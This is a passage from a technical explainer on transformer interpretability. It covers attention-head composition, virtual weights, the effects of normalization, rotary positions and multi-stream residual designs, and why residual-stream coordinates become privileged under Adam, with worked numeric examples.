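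For example, suppose a head with one internal dimension has query row $(1,0,1,0)$ and key row $(2,1,0,1)$. At position $i$, the rest of the stream is $(0,0,2,0)$ and the writer adds $w = (1,1,0,0)$, so the query is 2 + 1 = 3. At position $j$, the rest is $(0,0,0,1)$ and the writer adds $3w$, so the key is 1 + 9 = 10. The score is the product of the query and key, 3 × 10 = 30.

| Where the writer's output enters | Term | Value |
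|---|---|---|
| Neither side | $\bar{x}_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, \bar{x}_j$ | 2 × 1 = 2 |
| Keys | $\bar{x}_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, \Delta_j$ | 2 × 9 = 18 |
| Queries | $\Delta_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, \bar{x}_j$ | 1 × 1 = 1 |
| Both | $\Delta_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, \Delta_j$ | 1 × 9 = 9 |

Influence through the keys is called K-composition, and influence through the queries is called Q-composition. If $W_{OV}$ is the earlier head's OV matrix, the product $W_{QK} W_{OV}$ determines K-composition and $W_{QK}^{\top} W_{OV}$ determines Q-composition. The term with the earlier head's output on both sides has no separate name. Wang shows that this term vanishes if either product is zero, and therefore doesn't count it as a separate channel. On a particular input, it can still be larger than one of the one-sided terms, as in the example.

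The value in the first row isn't the score the model would produce without the writer, because $\bar{x}_i$ and $\bar{x}_j$ include the outputs of components between the two heads, which may depend on the writer's output.

Induction depends on K-composition. Suppose a previous-token head attends entirely to the token before each position. The term that combines its output in the key with the plain embedding in the query is then

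$$t_i^{\top} \big(W_E^{\top} W_{QK}\, W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\, W_E\big)\, t_{j-1} .$$

The matrix in brackets compares the current token with the token just before position $j$. For induction, its entries must be large where the two tokens are the same, so that the head attends to whatever followed the earlier occurrence. Elhage and colleagues tested this with the matrix's eigenvalues, which should be mostly positive if tokens match themselves. In their two-layer model, the eigenvalues were strongly positive for every induction head, as were those of the matrices that copy the attended token to the output. This is good support for the explanation, because a matrix with equally large entries could have produced strong K-composition while steering the heads away from matching tokens.

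### Virtual attention heads

In V-composition, the earlier head's output feeds into the later head's values, which changes what the later head moves but not where it attends. The last sum in the two-layer expansion consists of these terms. In each term, the pair of heads acts like one additional head with the attention pattern $A^{h_2}A^{h_1}$ and the OV matrix $W_{OV}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1}$, which Elhage and colleagues call a virtual attention head.

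Two previous-token heads in different layers are the simplest example. The first copies information from each position to the next, and the second copies the result one position further, so together they fetch information from two tokens back. The 2021 paper suggests that this may be why its researchers often saw heads that attend one token back but none that attend two back. Heads could also combine to find, say, the subject of the previous clause. Q- and K-composition can't produce a combined head this way, because their effect passes through the later head's softmax.

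A virtual head has no weights of its own. The two real heads' attention patterns determine its pattern, and its OV matrix has rank at most 64 in GPT-2 small. That matrix is zero if the second head's values don't depend on any direction in which the first head writes. Still, there are many possible virtual heads, because GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 9,504 pairs in which one head is in an earlier layer than the other. Elhage and colleagues speculate that virtual heads could suit tasks that would waste a whole head because they require moving little information, such as checking whether a text is in the past tense.

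To find out whether such chains matter, they devised a way to remove them without computing every path:

1. Run the model normally and save all the attention weights.
2. Run it again with those weights forced. Save each head's output, but add zeros to the stream instead. Only the direct path now reaches the logits. Record the loss, the measure of prediction error.
3. Run it again with the same weights. Save each head's new output, but add the one saved in step 2. The heads in step 2 saw only embeddings, so the logits now include the direct path and all paths through one head. Record the loss.
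4. Repeat, each time adding the outputs saved in the previous run. Every repetition allows chains with one more head.

The drop in loss from one run to the next measures what chains of that length contribute beyond the shorter ones. A two-layer model is complete again by the fourth run, and a twelve-layer model would need 14 runs despite its trillions of paths.

In the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues examined, adding the paths through two heads lowered the loss only slightly. Most of the benefit from heads came from single-head paths, mainly those through the second layer. These single-head paths can still depend on both layers, because the procedure holds the attention weights at their normal values throughout. In step 3, an induction head therefore still attends to the right token even though the previous-token head's output never reaches its keys, so the procedure counts the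 benefit of K-composition as part of a single-head path.

The researchers later fixed a bug in a diagram of composition between the model's heads. The corrected diagram shows that two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens. The bug affected only the diagram, so the result about chains still holds.

That result concerns the average loss of one small model without MLPs. Even in that model, a chain could matter greatly for a rare kind of text and barely change the average. Larger models have far more possible chains, and Elhage and colleagues expected virtual heads to be more important there. Later work has found cases of V-composition:

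- In GPT-2 small's circuit for indirect object identification, duplicate-token head 3.0 feeds the values of inhibition head 7.9, as Merullo and colleagues describe.
- *Benchmarking and Understanding Compositional Relational Reasoning of LLMs* (2024) traces important paths in Vicuna-33B, a much larger model, in which heads that attend locally feed the values of induction heads. The researchers intervened on both kinds of head together, which tests the heads but doesn't isolate the link between them.
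- Adhikari also trained a two-layer model with one head per layer and subtracted the first layer's output from one input of the second head at a time. Accuracy fell by about 100% for the queries, 93% for the values and 27% for the keys.

Adhikari's figures show that even a tiny model can depend on V-composition, but they are hard to interpret as amounts of information. Each of the first two drops took accuracy below one in six, the rate expected from guessing among the names, so the subtraction must have pushed the model towards wrong answers. The head was also as wide as the stream, so it could read every direction, unlike a head in GPT-2.

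### Where the multiplication stops

The same kind of product connects tokens, heads and neurons. For an MLP with input matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ and output matrix $W_{\text{out}}$, the virtual weights are:

| From | To | Virtual weights |
|---|---|---|
| Token | Neuron at the same position | $W_{\text{in}} W_E$ |
| Token, through head $h$ | Neuron at the position where $h$ writes | $W_{\text{in}} W_{OV}^h W_E$, scaled by the attention weight |
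| Neuron | Logits | $W_U W_{\text{out}}$ |
| Neuron | Neuron in a later MLP | $W_{\text{in}}^{\text{later}} W_{\text{out}}$ |

In a one-layer model, the first two rows account for a neuron's entire input. In a model of any depth, the third row gives the entire effect of the last MLP's neurons on the logits, ignoring the final normalization, but only the direct effect of neurons in earlier layers.

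Elhage and colleagues compare the weights into a transformer neuron to those in a convolutional network, an image model in which a neuron has separate weights for each relative position. A transformer neuron has one set of weights for its own position and another for each attention head. If a head always attends one token back, its set corresponds exactly to a convolutional network's weights for the previous position.

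The product can't be continued through an MLP neuron, as $W_U W_{\text{out}} W_{\text{in}} W_E$, to get a token's effect on the logits, because the neuron's function is nonlinear. Take a neuron that passes on positive readings and turns negative ones into zero. If a token contributes 3 to its reading and a head contributes −4, the total is −1 and the neuron outputs 0. Without the head, it would have output 3. The token's effect beyond the neuron depends on everything else the neuron reads, so no fixed number can represent it. A virtual weight covers one linear step, from a unit's output to the next unit's input. It can extend through a chain of heads only while the attention weights are held fixed.

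Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, carried out the full expansion for a one-layer transformer with an MLP. The model has four heads, a stream of 256 numbers and no normalization, so the products of its matrices need no correction. The researchers replaced its 1,024 neurons with 4,096 learned units called features, and added back the small part of the MLP's output that the features failed to reproduce. The result has six families of virtual weights:

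- from tokens to logits, directly and through heads;
- from tokens to features, directly and through heads;
- from features to logits;
- between pairs of tokens, for the attention scores.

No family runs from a token through a feature to a logit, because the feature's nonlinearity lies in between. The expansion also turns the model's 2.9 million parameters into 331 million virtual weights, since every pair of endpoints now has its own weight.

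In the original model, those numbers are not independent. The direct weight from one token to another's logit is the dot product of an embedding and a row of the unembedding, each with 256 entries. Changing the embedding to alter that one weight would usually also alter the token's weights to other logits and to the features, and its weights in the attention scores. A researcher can delete a single virtual weight from the expanded model, but Turner, Wu and Batson note that no edit to the original parameters corresponds to that deletion.

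## What do normalization, rotary positions and newer residual designs change?

The equations so far leave out layer normalization and the effect of distance on a head's scores, and they treat every component as adding to one running sum. Nearly all current language models use some form of normalization, and most encode position by rotating queries and keys. Some large models released in 2026 do not use a single running sum.

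### Taking layer normalization apart

Before a component reads the stream vector $x$, layer normalization subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation $\sigma(x)$. It then multiplies each entry by a learned gain and adds a learned bias. Wang writes this as

$$\text{LN}(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma(x)}\,\text{diag}(\gamma)\Big(I - \tfrac{1}{d}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top}\Big)x + \beta ,$$

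where $\gamma$ holds the gains, $\beta$ the biases, $d$ is the width of the stream and $\mathbf{1}$ is the vector of all ones. Subtracting the mean is a projection that removes one dimension, the direction $\mathbf{1}$. This projection, the gains and the biases are the same for every input, so one can fold them into the matrix $W$ that reads the result:

$$W\,\text{LN}(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma(x)}\,\widetilde{W}x + W\beta, \qquad \widetilde{W} = W\,\text{diag}(\gamma)\Big(I - \tfrac{1}{d}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top}\Big).$$

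Virtual weights should use $\widetilde{W}$ instead of $W$, and the difference can be large. In the four-number stream, the write directions $w = (1,1,0,0)$ and $u = (0,0,1,1)$ add up to $(1,1,1,1)$, the direction that normalization removes. Reader C, $(2,1,0,0)$, had a virtual weight of 3 from $w$ and 0 from $u$. With all gains equal to 1, folding turns C into $(1.25, 0.25, -0.75, -0.75)$, and its virtual weights become 1.5 and −1.5. After normalization, no reader can distinguish adding a unit of $w$ from subtracting a unit of $u$, because the two differ only by $(1,1,1,1)$.

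Losing one dimension out of four is severe, but GPT-2 small loses only one out of 768. Many newer models use a variant called RMSNorm, which doesn't subtract the mean and so loses none. (In both versions the gain acts on each coordinate separately, which is one reason researchers suspect normalization of giving some coordinates special roles.)

### The scalar that doesn't fold

The division by $\sigma(x)$ remains, and $\sigma(x)$ depends on everything in the stream. Suppose one writer adds $(1,-1,0,0)$, which reader A, also $(1,-1,0,0)$, reads as 2 before normalization. If another writer adds a nonzero multiple of $(0,0,1,-1)$, that reading stays at 2, but $\sigma(x)$ increases, so A's reading after normalization shrinks.

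| Units from the other writer | Stream | $\sigma$ | What A receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −1, 1, −1) | 1 | 2 |
| 7 | (1, −1, 7, −7) | 5 | 0.4 |

The virtual weight from the other writer to A is zero, but that writer's larger output reduces A's reading by 80%. By increasing $\sigma$, any writer can weaken what every later reader receives at that position.

For one reader at one position, normalization divides every writer's contribution by the same $\sigma$, so it doesn't change which contributions are largest. Wang points out that this doesn't hold for paths through different layers, because each read along a path has its own $\sigma$. Suppose $\sigma$ is 3 where a middle component reads and 10 at the unembedding. A path through the middle component whose weights multiply to 6 then contributes 6/(3 × 10) = 0.2 per unit. A direct path with a weight of 4 contributes 4/10 = 0.4, which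 is twice as much despite its smaller weight.

Depth makes the problem worse. *Attention Residuals* (Kimi Team, 2026) describes how the stream grows as layers add to it, so that each layer's share of the total shrinks. The same write therefore tends to have less effect the later a component reads it. An attention head compares two normalized vectors, which divides the score by $\sigma$ at both positions, so a head's scores for two tokens can differ just because the rest of the stream is larger at one of them.

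Elhage and colleagues left normalization out of their equations, noting that it merges into the neighbouring weights up to a variable scaling. A common way to handle the scaling is to run the model, record each $\sigma$, and treat it as a constant. The contributions then add up exactly to what the reader received in that run. But a contribution doesn't give the effect of removing it, because removing it would also change $\sigma$.

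### Removing normalization from a trained model

Stefan Heimersheim reported in a 2024 workshop paper that fine-tuning could remove layer normalization from GPT-2. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced $\sigma$ with a fixed average, one normalization step at a time, and trained the model briefly after each replacement to let it adapt. Removing all the steps at once ruined the model.

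The table compares models fine-tuned with and without normalization. It gives their prediction loss on OpenWebText, the collection of web pages used for the fine-tuning. The last column gives the increase in loss on a second collection, the Pile, over the best model that kept normalization. The researchers removed Pile sequences containing tokens that never occur in OpenWebText.

| Model | Loss with normalization | Loss without | Increase | Increase on filtered Pile |
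|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 0.067 | 0.086 |
| GPT-2 medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 0.025 | 0.096 |
| GPT-2 large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 0.014 | 0.081 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

These drops in performance are small, though longer fine-tuning didn't eliminate them. The modified GPT-2 XL also failed badly on a few unusual sequences. Without the filter, its average loss on the Pile was 130, while its median loss was 1.09, close to the original model's 1.01.

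In the new models, every read from the stream is exactly linear apart from a constant. Baroni and colleagues checked this at the unembedding, using direct logit attribution with a recorded $\sigma$. They compared its estimate for each attention head in GPT-2 small with the change in the logit when they subtracted the head's output from the final stream. In the original model, the estimates were off by an average of 49% of the average effect. In the model without normalization, the error was necessarily zero, because the two calculations become the same formula. The 49% is more informative, because direct logit attribution is a standard tool and most people apply it to models with normalization.

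A model without normalization still has the softmax in attention and the nonlinear function in the MLPs. Baroni and colleagues also tested attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing an activation with its value from another prompt. Many researchers had blamed normalization for the method's errors, but on 480 indirect object identification prompts, the method was no more accurate without normalization.

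Some neurons appear to work mainly through $\sigma$. "Confidence neurons" in the last MLP have large output weights but affect all logits about equally, so their direct effect on the ranking of tokens is small. In GPT-2 medium, fixing any of three such neurons at its average value raised the loss, but doing the same in the version without normalization had no effect. A table of virtual weights would not show this influence through $\sigma$.

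The models without normalization only approximate the originals. They are more overconfident, and their residual stream behaves differently at the first token. In the original GPT-2 medium, the first token's vector grows to a length of about 3,600, several times that of other tokens. Without normalization, its length stays between about 300 and 500. A circuit found in one version therefore needs checking in the other.

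### One QK matrix for every distance

Instead of adding a position vector to the stream as GPT-2 does, Pythia, Llama and many other models use rotary encoding. It groups the entries of each query and key into pairs, treats each pair as a point in a plane, and turns the point by an angle proportional to the token's position. The dot product of a query at position $i$ and a key at position $j$ then depends on the distance between them. Leaving out normalization again, the score before scaling is

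$$q_i^{\top} R(i-j)\,k_j = x_i^{\top}\, W_Q^{\top} R(i-j)\, W_K\, x_j ,$$

where $R$ is the rotation for that distance.

If a head has a single pair of dimensions that rotates by 30° per token, and the query and key are both $(1,0)$ before rotation, their score is 1 at distance zero, 0 at three tokens and −1 at six. The same content in the stream can therefore increase attention at one distance and reduce it at another.

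A head therefore has a separate QK matrix, $W_Q^{\top} R(\delta) W_K$, for each distance $\delta$, or 2,048 matrices for a context of 2,048 tokens. The product for K-composition becomes $W_Q^{\top} R(\delta) W_K W_{OV}$, so the strength of K-composition between two heads depends on $\delta$, as does the strength of Q-composition. Values don't rotate, so OV matrices and V-composition are unaffected.

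The read subspaces don't change either. The rotation acts on the head's low-dimensional internal vectors after $W_K$ has read the stream, so a component whose output $W_K$ maps to zero can't affect the keys at any distance. The rotation changes only how much each direction $W_K$ reads contributes to the attention score for a given query.

For a head that attends at a fixed distance, one can compute the product at that distance, such as one token for a previous-token head. That doesn't work for an induction head, because the earlier occurrence of the current token could be anywhere in the text. Averaging the matrices over many distances can cancel the effect completely. In the 30° example, the average over twelve consecutive distances is zero. Averaging the sizes of the products avoids this cancellation but doesn't show at which distances the connection works.

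Another option is to leave the rotation out, which means scoring every pair of heads at distance zero. Wang's formulas for Q- and K-composition contain no rotation, although Wang also applies them to Pythia models. Pythia rotates only a quarter of each head's query and key dimensions, so the omission affects only part of each score. It would matter more in models that rotate all of them. (Rotary models also have no position matrix among their weights, so Wang estimates one from activations.) On a particular text the distances are known, so a score can still be split exactly into four terms by putting the right $R(i-j)$ in the middle of each, but the result describes that text and not the model in general.

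### Several streams instead of one

Hyper-connections, introduced in 2024, replace the single stream with several parallel ones, usually four. Each layer reads a weighted sum of the streams, writes its output back to them in different amounts, and mixes the streams with one another. If the rows of $X_l$ are the streams before layer $l$, the update is

$$X_{l+1} = B_l X_l + c_l\, F_l(a_l X_l) .$$

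Here $a_l$ holds the reading weights, $c_l$ holds the writing weights, and $B_l$ is the mixing matrix. $F_l$ is the ordinary attention or MLP layer, which still takes in and outputs one vector of normal width.

The DeepSeek paper *mHC* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that this design becomes unstable in large models. A signal passes through a long product of mixing matrices, which could amplify it by a factor of nearly 3,000 in a model with 27 billion parameters. The paper's manifold-constrained version requires each mixing matrix to have nonnegative entries, with every row and column summing to one. This reduced the largest amplification to a factor of about 1.6, and the final loss was 0.021 lower than with a single stream. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) uses the constrained design in models with 284 billion and 1.6 trillion parameters. *Motif 3* (2026) uses a modified four-stream version that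 rescales the writes to prevent extreme activations.

Xie and colleagues expand the update into a sum over earlier layers, and one can derive the new virtual weights from it. The mixing matrices combine streams but never combine the coordinates within a stream. What layer $l$ wrote therefore reaches layer $m$ in its original direction, multiplied by a single number:

$$g_{l \to m} = a_m B_{m-1} \cdots B_{l+1}\, c_l .$$

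The direct connection is $g_{l \to m}\, W_{\text{in}} W_{\text{out}}$, which is the earlier product multiplied by $g_{l \to m}$. Suppose there are two streams, and layer $l$ writes only to the first while layer $m$ reads only from the second. If each layer in between keeps 80% of each stream and takes 20% from the other, $g$ is 0.2 with one layer in between and 0.32 with two, and it approaches 0.5 as more are added. If the layers didn't mix the streams at all, $g$ would be zero, and $m$ would receive nothing directly from $l$ even if the directions $m$ reads matched the directions $l$ writes perfectly.

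With hyper-connections, a reader can weight one writer more heavily than another even if both write in the same direction, as long as they are in different layers. But because $g$ differs between writing layers, the old virtual weights no longer correctly rank all the writers into one reader. $g$ also can't be determined from the weights alone, since the model computes part of $a$, $B$ and $c$ from the streams at each token.

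There is little evidence so far on how trained models use the extra streams. Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, trained a constrained model with 781 million parameters and four streams, numbered 0 to 3. They set two streams to zero in one layer, restored one of them, and measured how much of the damage to the model's predictions this undid. Restoring either stream 0 or stream 2 undid most of the damage from zeroing both (81% and 75% on average), so the two seem largely redundant. After zeroing streams 1 and 3, restoring stream 3 undid 82% of the damage and restoring stream 1 only 67%, although their activations had looked similar.

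These results come from one fairly weak model, which passed the researchers' knowledge check on only 65 of 21,919 factual prompts. Erasing a whole stream also doesn't show which directions within it mattered. *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) tries giving the streams different training objectives, which might make their roles easier to tell apart.

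### Choosing among earlier layers

The Kimi Team's design, attention residuals, lets each layer choose how much of every earlier layer's output to take in. The input to layer $l$ is

$$h_l = \sum_{i<l} \alpha_{i \to l}\, v_i, \qquad \alpha_{i \to l} \propto \exp\!\big(w_l^{\top}\,\text{RMSNorm}(v_i)\big),$$

where $v_0$ is the embedding, every other $v_i$ is the output of layer $i$, and $w_l$ is a learned vector. The weights $\alpha$ sum to one. By contrast, as *Depth Memory* (2026) points out, a standard stream gives every earlier layer the same weight.

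The virtual weights from layer $i$ to layer $l$ are now $\alpha_{i \to l}\, W_{\text{in}} W_{\text{out}}$. A layer can scale each earlier output as a whole, but unlike a DenseNet layer, it has no separate weight matrix for each one. In a standard residual stream, a component's output stays until another component cancels it. Here a layer can give an old output almost no weight, and a later layer can still give it a large one, so there is less need for neurons that cancel old outputs.

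Storing every layer's output takes a lot of memory in large models, so the Kimi Team also tested a version that adds up the outputs within each block of layers and assigns weights to these sums instead of to individual layers. About eight blocks were enough to keep most of the benefit. This version reached the same loss as a standard model trained with 1.25 times as much computation. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model that uses it, with four attention layers and four MLP-type layers per block. Once a block is complete, all its layers share one weight, so their outputs are still added together as in a standard residual stream.

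### What carries over

In each of these designs, a writer's direct effect on a reader is still the product of their matrices times a scalar, divided by $\sigma$.

| Design | Extra factor | Source of the factor |
|---|---|---|
| Single stream | 1 | fixed |
| Hyper-connections | $g$, positive or negative | reading, mixing and writing weights at that token |
| Manifold-constrained version | $g$, never negative | the same, with constraints |
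| Attention residuals | $\alpha$, between 0 and 1 | softmax over earlier outputs at that token |

The outputs of all heads in one layer are scaled by the same factor on the way to a given later layer. Read and write subspaces therefore keep their meaning, and we can still use virtual weights to rank the heads of one layer by their direct effect on a reader. Ranking writers from different layers requires running the model and recording the factors.

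We can still expand the model into a sum of paths if we hold the factors at their recorded values, as we do with attention weights. Peng and colleagues froze the mixing matrices this way in their experiment. When the factors are not frozen, a component that writes to the stream can also have an effect by changing them. In attention residuals, for example, an output that matches $w_l$ more closely reduces the weight on every other layer's output, including outputs orthogonal to it.

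## Do the stream's coordinates mean anything?

A transformer's equations give no meaning to individual coordinates of the residual stream, because rotating the whole stream and adjusting the weights to match leaves the outputs unchanged. Yet in many trained models, a few coordinates are far larger than the rest. Experiments suggest that these large values line up with single coordinates mainly because of the optimizer, the rule that updates the weights during training.

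### Rotating the stream

An orthogonal matrix $Q$ is a square matrix with $Q^{\top}Q = I$. Multiplying a vector by $Q$ rotates it, possibly with a reflection, and preserves all lengths and angles. To rotate a model's stream, change every matrix that writes to it and every matrix that reads from it:

$$W_{\text{out}} \to Q\,W_{\text{out}}, \qquad W_{\text{in}} \to W_{\text{in}}\,Q^{\top}.$$

The embeddings and output biases count as writers, and the unembedding counts as a reader.

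The proof follows the stream through the model, leaving normalization aside for now. The embeddings now start the stream at $Qx$ instead of $x$. If the stream is $Qx$ when a component reads it, the component receives $W_{\text{in}}Q^{\top}Qx = W_{\text{in}}x$, exactly as before. Everything it computes internally is therefore the same, including any softmax or nonlinear function. If the result is $z$, the component writes $QW_{\text{out}}z$, and the stream becomes

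$$Qx + Q\,W_{\text{out}}z = Q\,(x + W_{\text{out}}z).$$

This is the original stream rotated by $Q$, so the same argument applies to the next component. At the end, the unembedding computes $W_U Q^{\top} Q x = W_U x$, so every logit is unchanged. The virtual weights don't change either, since $(W_{\text{in}}Q^{\top})(QW_{\text{out}}) = W_{\text{in}}W_{\text{out}}$.

In the four-number stream, turning the first two axes by 45 degrees changes $(a,b,c,d)$ into $\big(\tfrac{a+b}{\sqrt2}, \tfrac{b-a}{\sqrt2}, c, d\big)$.

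| | Before | After | Reading before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer 1's direction $w$ | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (√2, 0, 0, 0) | |
| Stream $3w + 5u$ | (3, 3, 5, 5) | (3√2, 0, 5, 5) | |
| Reader A | (1, −1, 0, 0) | (0, −√2, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Reader B | (1, 0, 2, 0) | (1/√2, −1/√2, 2, 0) | 13 |
| Reader C | (2, 1, 0, 0) | (3/√2, −1/√2, 0, 0) | 9 |

Before the rotation, writer 1 and reader A used the same two coordinates. Afterwards they share none, but A still reads zero from writer 1.

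*Transformer models are gauge invariant* (Van Nierop, 2024) compares this freedom to gauge symmetry in particle physics, a redundancy in the mathematical description of a system. The rotations of a 768-dimensional space have 294,528 degrees of freedom, so a very large family of weight settings describes the same model.

### What normalization requires

Without normalization, any invertible matrix $M$ would work in place of $Q$, as long as the readers use $M^{-1}$. RMSNorm narrows the choice because it divides the stream vector by the root mean square of its entries, which the change of coordinates must therefore preserve. *DOTResize* (2025), which presents a method for making models narrower, explains that rotations meet this condition because they preserve length, while invertible matrices in general don't. One also has to fold the learned gains into the reading matrices first, because each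 gain scales one coordinate.

Layer normalization complicates this because it subtracts the mean, which singles out the direction $(1,1,\dots,1)$, as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out. In the example, the turn changes the standard deviation of $(3,3,5,5)$ from 1 to about 2.08, so the readers would receive different values. The root mean square stays at $\sqrt{17}$. Subtracting the mean from every writer's output in advance solves the problem, because the stream then always has mean zero and layer normalization does the same as RMSNorm.

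*Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) proves the result block by block for models with RMSNorm. The freedom to rotate the stream disappears if something prevents the weights from absorbing the rotation. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) gives the example of an unembedding that stays frozen during training.

### Uses in compression

Several compression methods rely on this freedom. *SliceGPT* (2024) rotates the stream so that its axes line up with the principal components of real activations, which are orthogonal directions ranked by how much the activations vary along them. It then deletes the coordinates with the least variation, along with the matching rows and columns of the weights. The rotation doesn't change the model's output, so all the error comes from the deletion. *ProcrustesGPT* (2025) searches for rotations that make the weight matrices easier to compress in other ways, and *La RoSA* (2025)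 uses rotations that let a model treat many activations as zero.

*QuaRot* (2024) applies rotations to quantization, which saves memory by storing numbers at low precision. A simple four-bit scheme rounds every entry of a vector to one of 15 evenly spaced levels, with the outermost levels set by the largest entry. For the vector $(20, 1, -1, 1)$ the levels are about 2.86 apart, so it rounds to $(20, 0, 0, 0)$. A suitable rotation turns the original vector into $(10.5, 8.5, 10.5, 10.5)$. The levels are now 1.5 apart, and rounding gives $(10.5, 9, 10.5, 10.5)$. Rotating back gives $(20.25, 0.75, -0.75, 0.75)$, which is much closer to the original.

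The benefit can be very large in real models. In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) quantized a model with 1.4 billion parameters to four bits. Its perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on Wikipedia text was 14,476 with simple rounding and 16.6 with QuaRot.

### Coordinates that stand out

Rotation helps this much only because a few coordinates in the unrotated model are so large. Tim Dettmers found that in large transformers some coordinates are up to 20 times as large as any other. If the axes were arbitrary, a strong signal of length $L$ would typically contribute only about $L/\sqrt{d}$ to each of the stream's $d$ coordinates. A model with such large coordinates has a privileged basis, meaning that its axes differ systematically from other directions.

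In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) looked for the cause in an Anthropic model with 200 million parameters and a stream of 1,280 coordinates. On a test batch of 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens each, a typical layer had 20 to 60 coordinates that exceeded 6 in absolute value at least once.

To avoid depending on a threshold, they also measured kurtosis, which is high when a few entries are much larger than the others:

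$$\text{Kurt}(x) = \frac{\frac1d\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^4}{\Big(\frac1d\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2\Big)^2}.$$

Here $\bar x$ is the mean of the entries. Numbers drawn from a Gaussian distribution have a kurtosis of 3. The entries of a random direction in a high-dimensional space behave like Gaussian draws, so a stream that adds up signals in random directions should also have a kurtosis of about 3. By comparison, a vector with one entry of 20 and 1,279 entries of 1 or −1 has a kurtosis of about 73.

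The model's activations were far above 3. When the researchers applied a random rotation to the same activations, the kurtosis fell to almost exactly 3, so the large values really were aligned with the axes. (The converse doesn't hold. A kurtosis of 3 can't prove that a model has no privileged basis.)

### Ruling out normalization and rounding

Layer normalization was an obvious possible cause of the heavy-tailed activations because it treats coordinates separately. Elhage and colleagues replaced it with a version that doesn't subtract the mean and uses one gain for all coordinates, so it works the same way however the coordinates are rotated. The new model performed as well as the original, and its activations were, if anything, more heavy-tailed.

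Another possible cause was rounding, because computers lose digits when they add a small number to a much larger one. Neel Nanda and Alex Silverstein had speculated that models might therefore benefit from keeping large and small signals in separate coordinates. The researchers tested this by rotating the trained model's weights. This changed the loss, initially about 3.02, by much less than it varies between models that start from different random weights.

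Rounding could still affect the gradients during training, so they also trained two models with fixed random rotations built in. One used the same rotation for all reads from and writes to the stream (inverted for one of the two directions), and the other used a different rotation for each read and write.

Both models reached essentially the same loss as the original, and in both the stream's kurtosis was almost exactly 3. When the activations were rotated into the layers' own coordinates, they were about as heavy-tailed as the original's in the shared-rotation model, but only slightly heavy-tailed in the model with independent rotations. Large outliers therefore depend on many layers working in the same coordinate system, but the model can perform well without them. If separate coordinates helped with rounding, the model with independent rotations should have done worse.

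This left Adam, the standard optimizer for language models, as the most likely remaining cause. Elhage and colleagues reached this conclusion by elimination and noted that some other mechanism might still be responsible.

### How an optimizer can favour some axes

The simplest optimizer, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), changes the weights in proportion to the gradient. Adam also keeps running averages of each weight's gradient, $m_i$, and of its square, $v_i$, and updates the weight by

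$$\theta_i \to \theta_i - \eta\,\frac{m_i}{\sqrt{v_i}+\epsilon},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. On its first step, Adam therefore moves every weight by about $\eta$, however large or small the gradient is. Suppose the gradient for two weights is $(3,1)$:

| Optimizer | Step in the original axes | Step in axes turned by 45°, converted back |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | $-\eta\,(3, 1)$ | $-\eta\,(3, 1)$ |
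| Adam | $-\eta\,(1, 1)$ | $-\eta\,(1.41, 0)$ |

Rotating the initial weights of an SGD run rotates the whole run. Initial weights are usually independent Gaussian draws, so every rotation of them is equally likely. Every rotation of the final model is therefore equally likely too, and no coordinate can be systematically special. This argument fails for Adam because its steps depend on the axes. Adam is more likely to reach some rotated versions of a model than others, even though they all perform equally well.

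A direct comparison using a 12-million-parameter model trained on TinyStories, a set of synthetic children's stories, supports this. The model's excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near 0 throughout training with SGD and momentum. SGD reached the same loss, though it took about 16 times as many steps, so the difference can't be due to SGD having learned less.

### Separating the optimizer from other changes

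SGD is too slow for most language models, so *From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma et al., 2024) introduces OrthoAdam, a version of Adam without the bias toward the stored axes. It rotates each gradient by a fixed random matrix, applies Adam's rule, and rotates the resulting step back. Each set of weights has its own rotation, so the layers share no preferred axes.

They combined OrthoAdam with a change to attention called softmax-1. Ordinary softmax makes a head's attention weights sum to one even when nothing in the text is relevant, and heads often put most of that weight on the first token. Softmax-1 adds 1 to the denominator, which lets a head attend to almost nothing. In a 1.4-billion-parameter model, the two changes together reduced kurtosis at the first token from 1,657 to 3.1, and at other tokens from 352 to 3.0.

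Smaller models with 130 million parameters show what each change contributes:

| Change | GPT-2 style: first token | GPT-2 style: other tokens | Llama style: first token | Llama style: other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 515 | 142 | 435 | 170 |
| Softmax-1 only | 175 | 144 | 208 | 181 |
| OrthoAdam only | 446 | 20 | 436 | 170 |
| Both | 10 | 7 | 4 | 7 |

In the GPT-2-style model, OrthoAdam accounted for most of the drop at ordinary tokens, while softmax-1 alone helped only at the first token. In the Llama-style model, OrthoAdam had no effect without softmax-1.

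Shorter training runs also compared optimizers and normalization methods. With softmax-1 and a single gain for all coordinates, kurtosis was 140 with Adam, 5.0 with SGD and momentum, and 3.0 with OrthoAdam. But even with OrthoAdam, kurtosis was 381 when RMSNorm used its usual separate gain for each coordinate, 188 with layer normalization, and 323 with ordinary softmax.

Changing the optimizer therefore doesn't always stop a model from favouring particular coordinates, because a separate gain for each coordinate can have this effect under any optimizer. The role of softmax is harder to explain, since it acts on attention scores, which don't change when the stream rotates. Something else must still depend on the axes during training, and heavy attention to the first token may amplify that dependence.

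### Why normalization still matters

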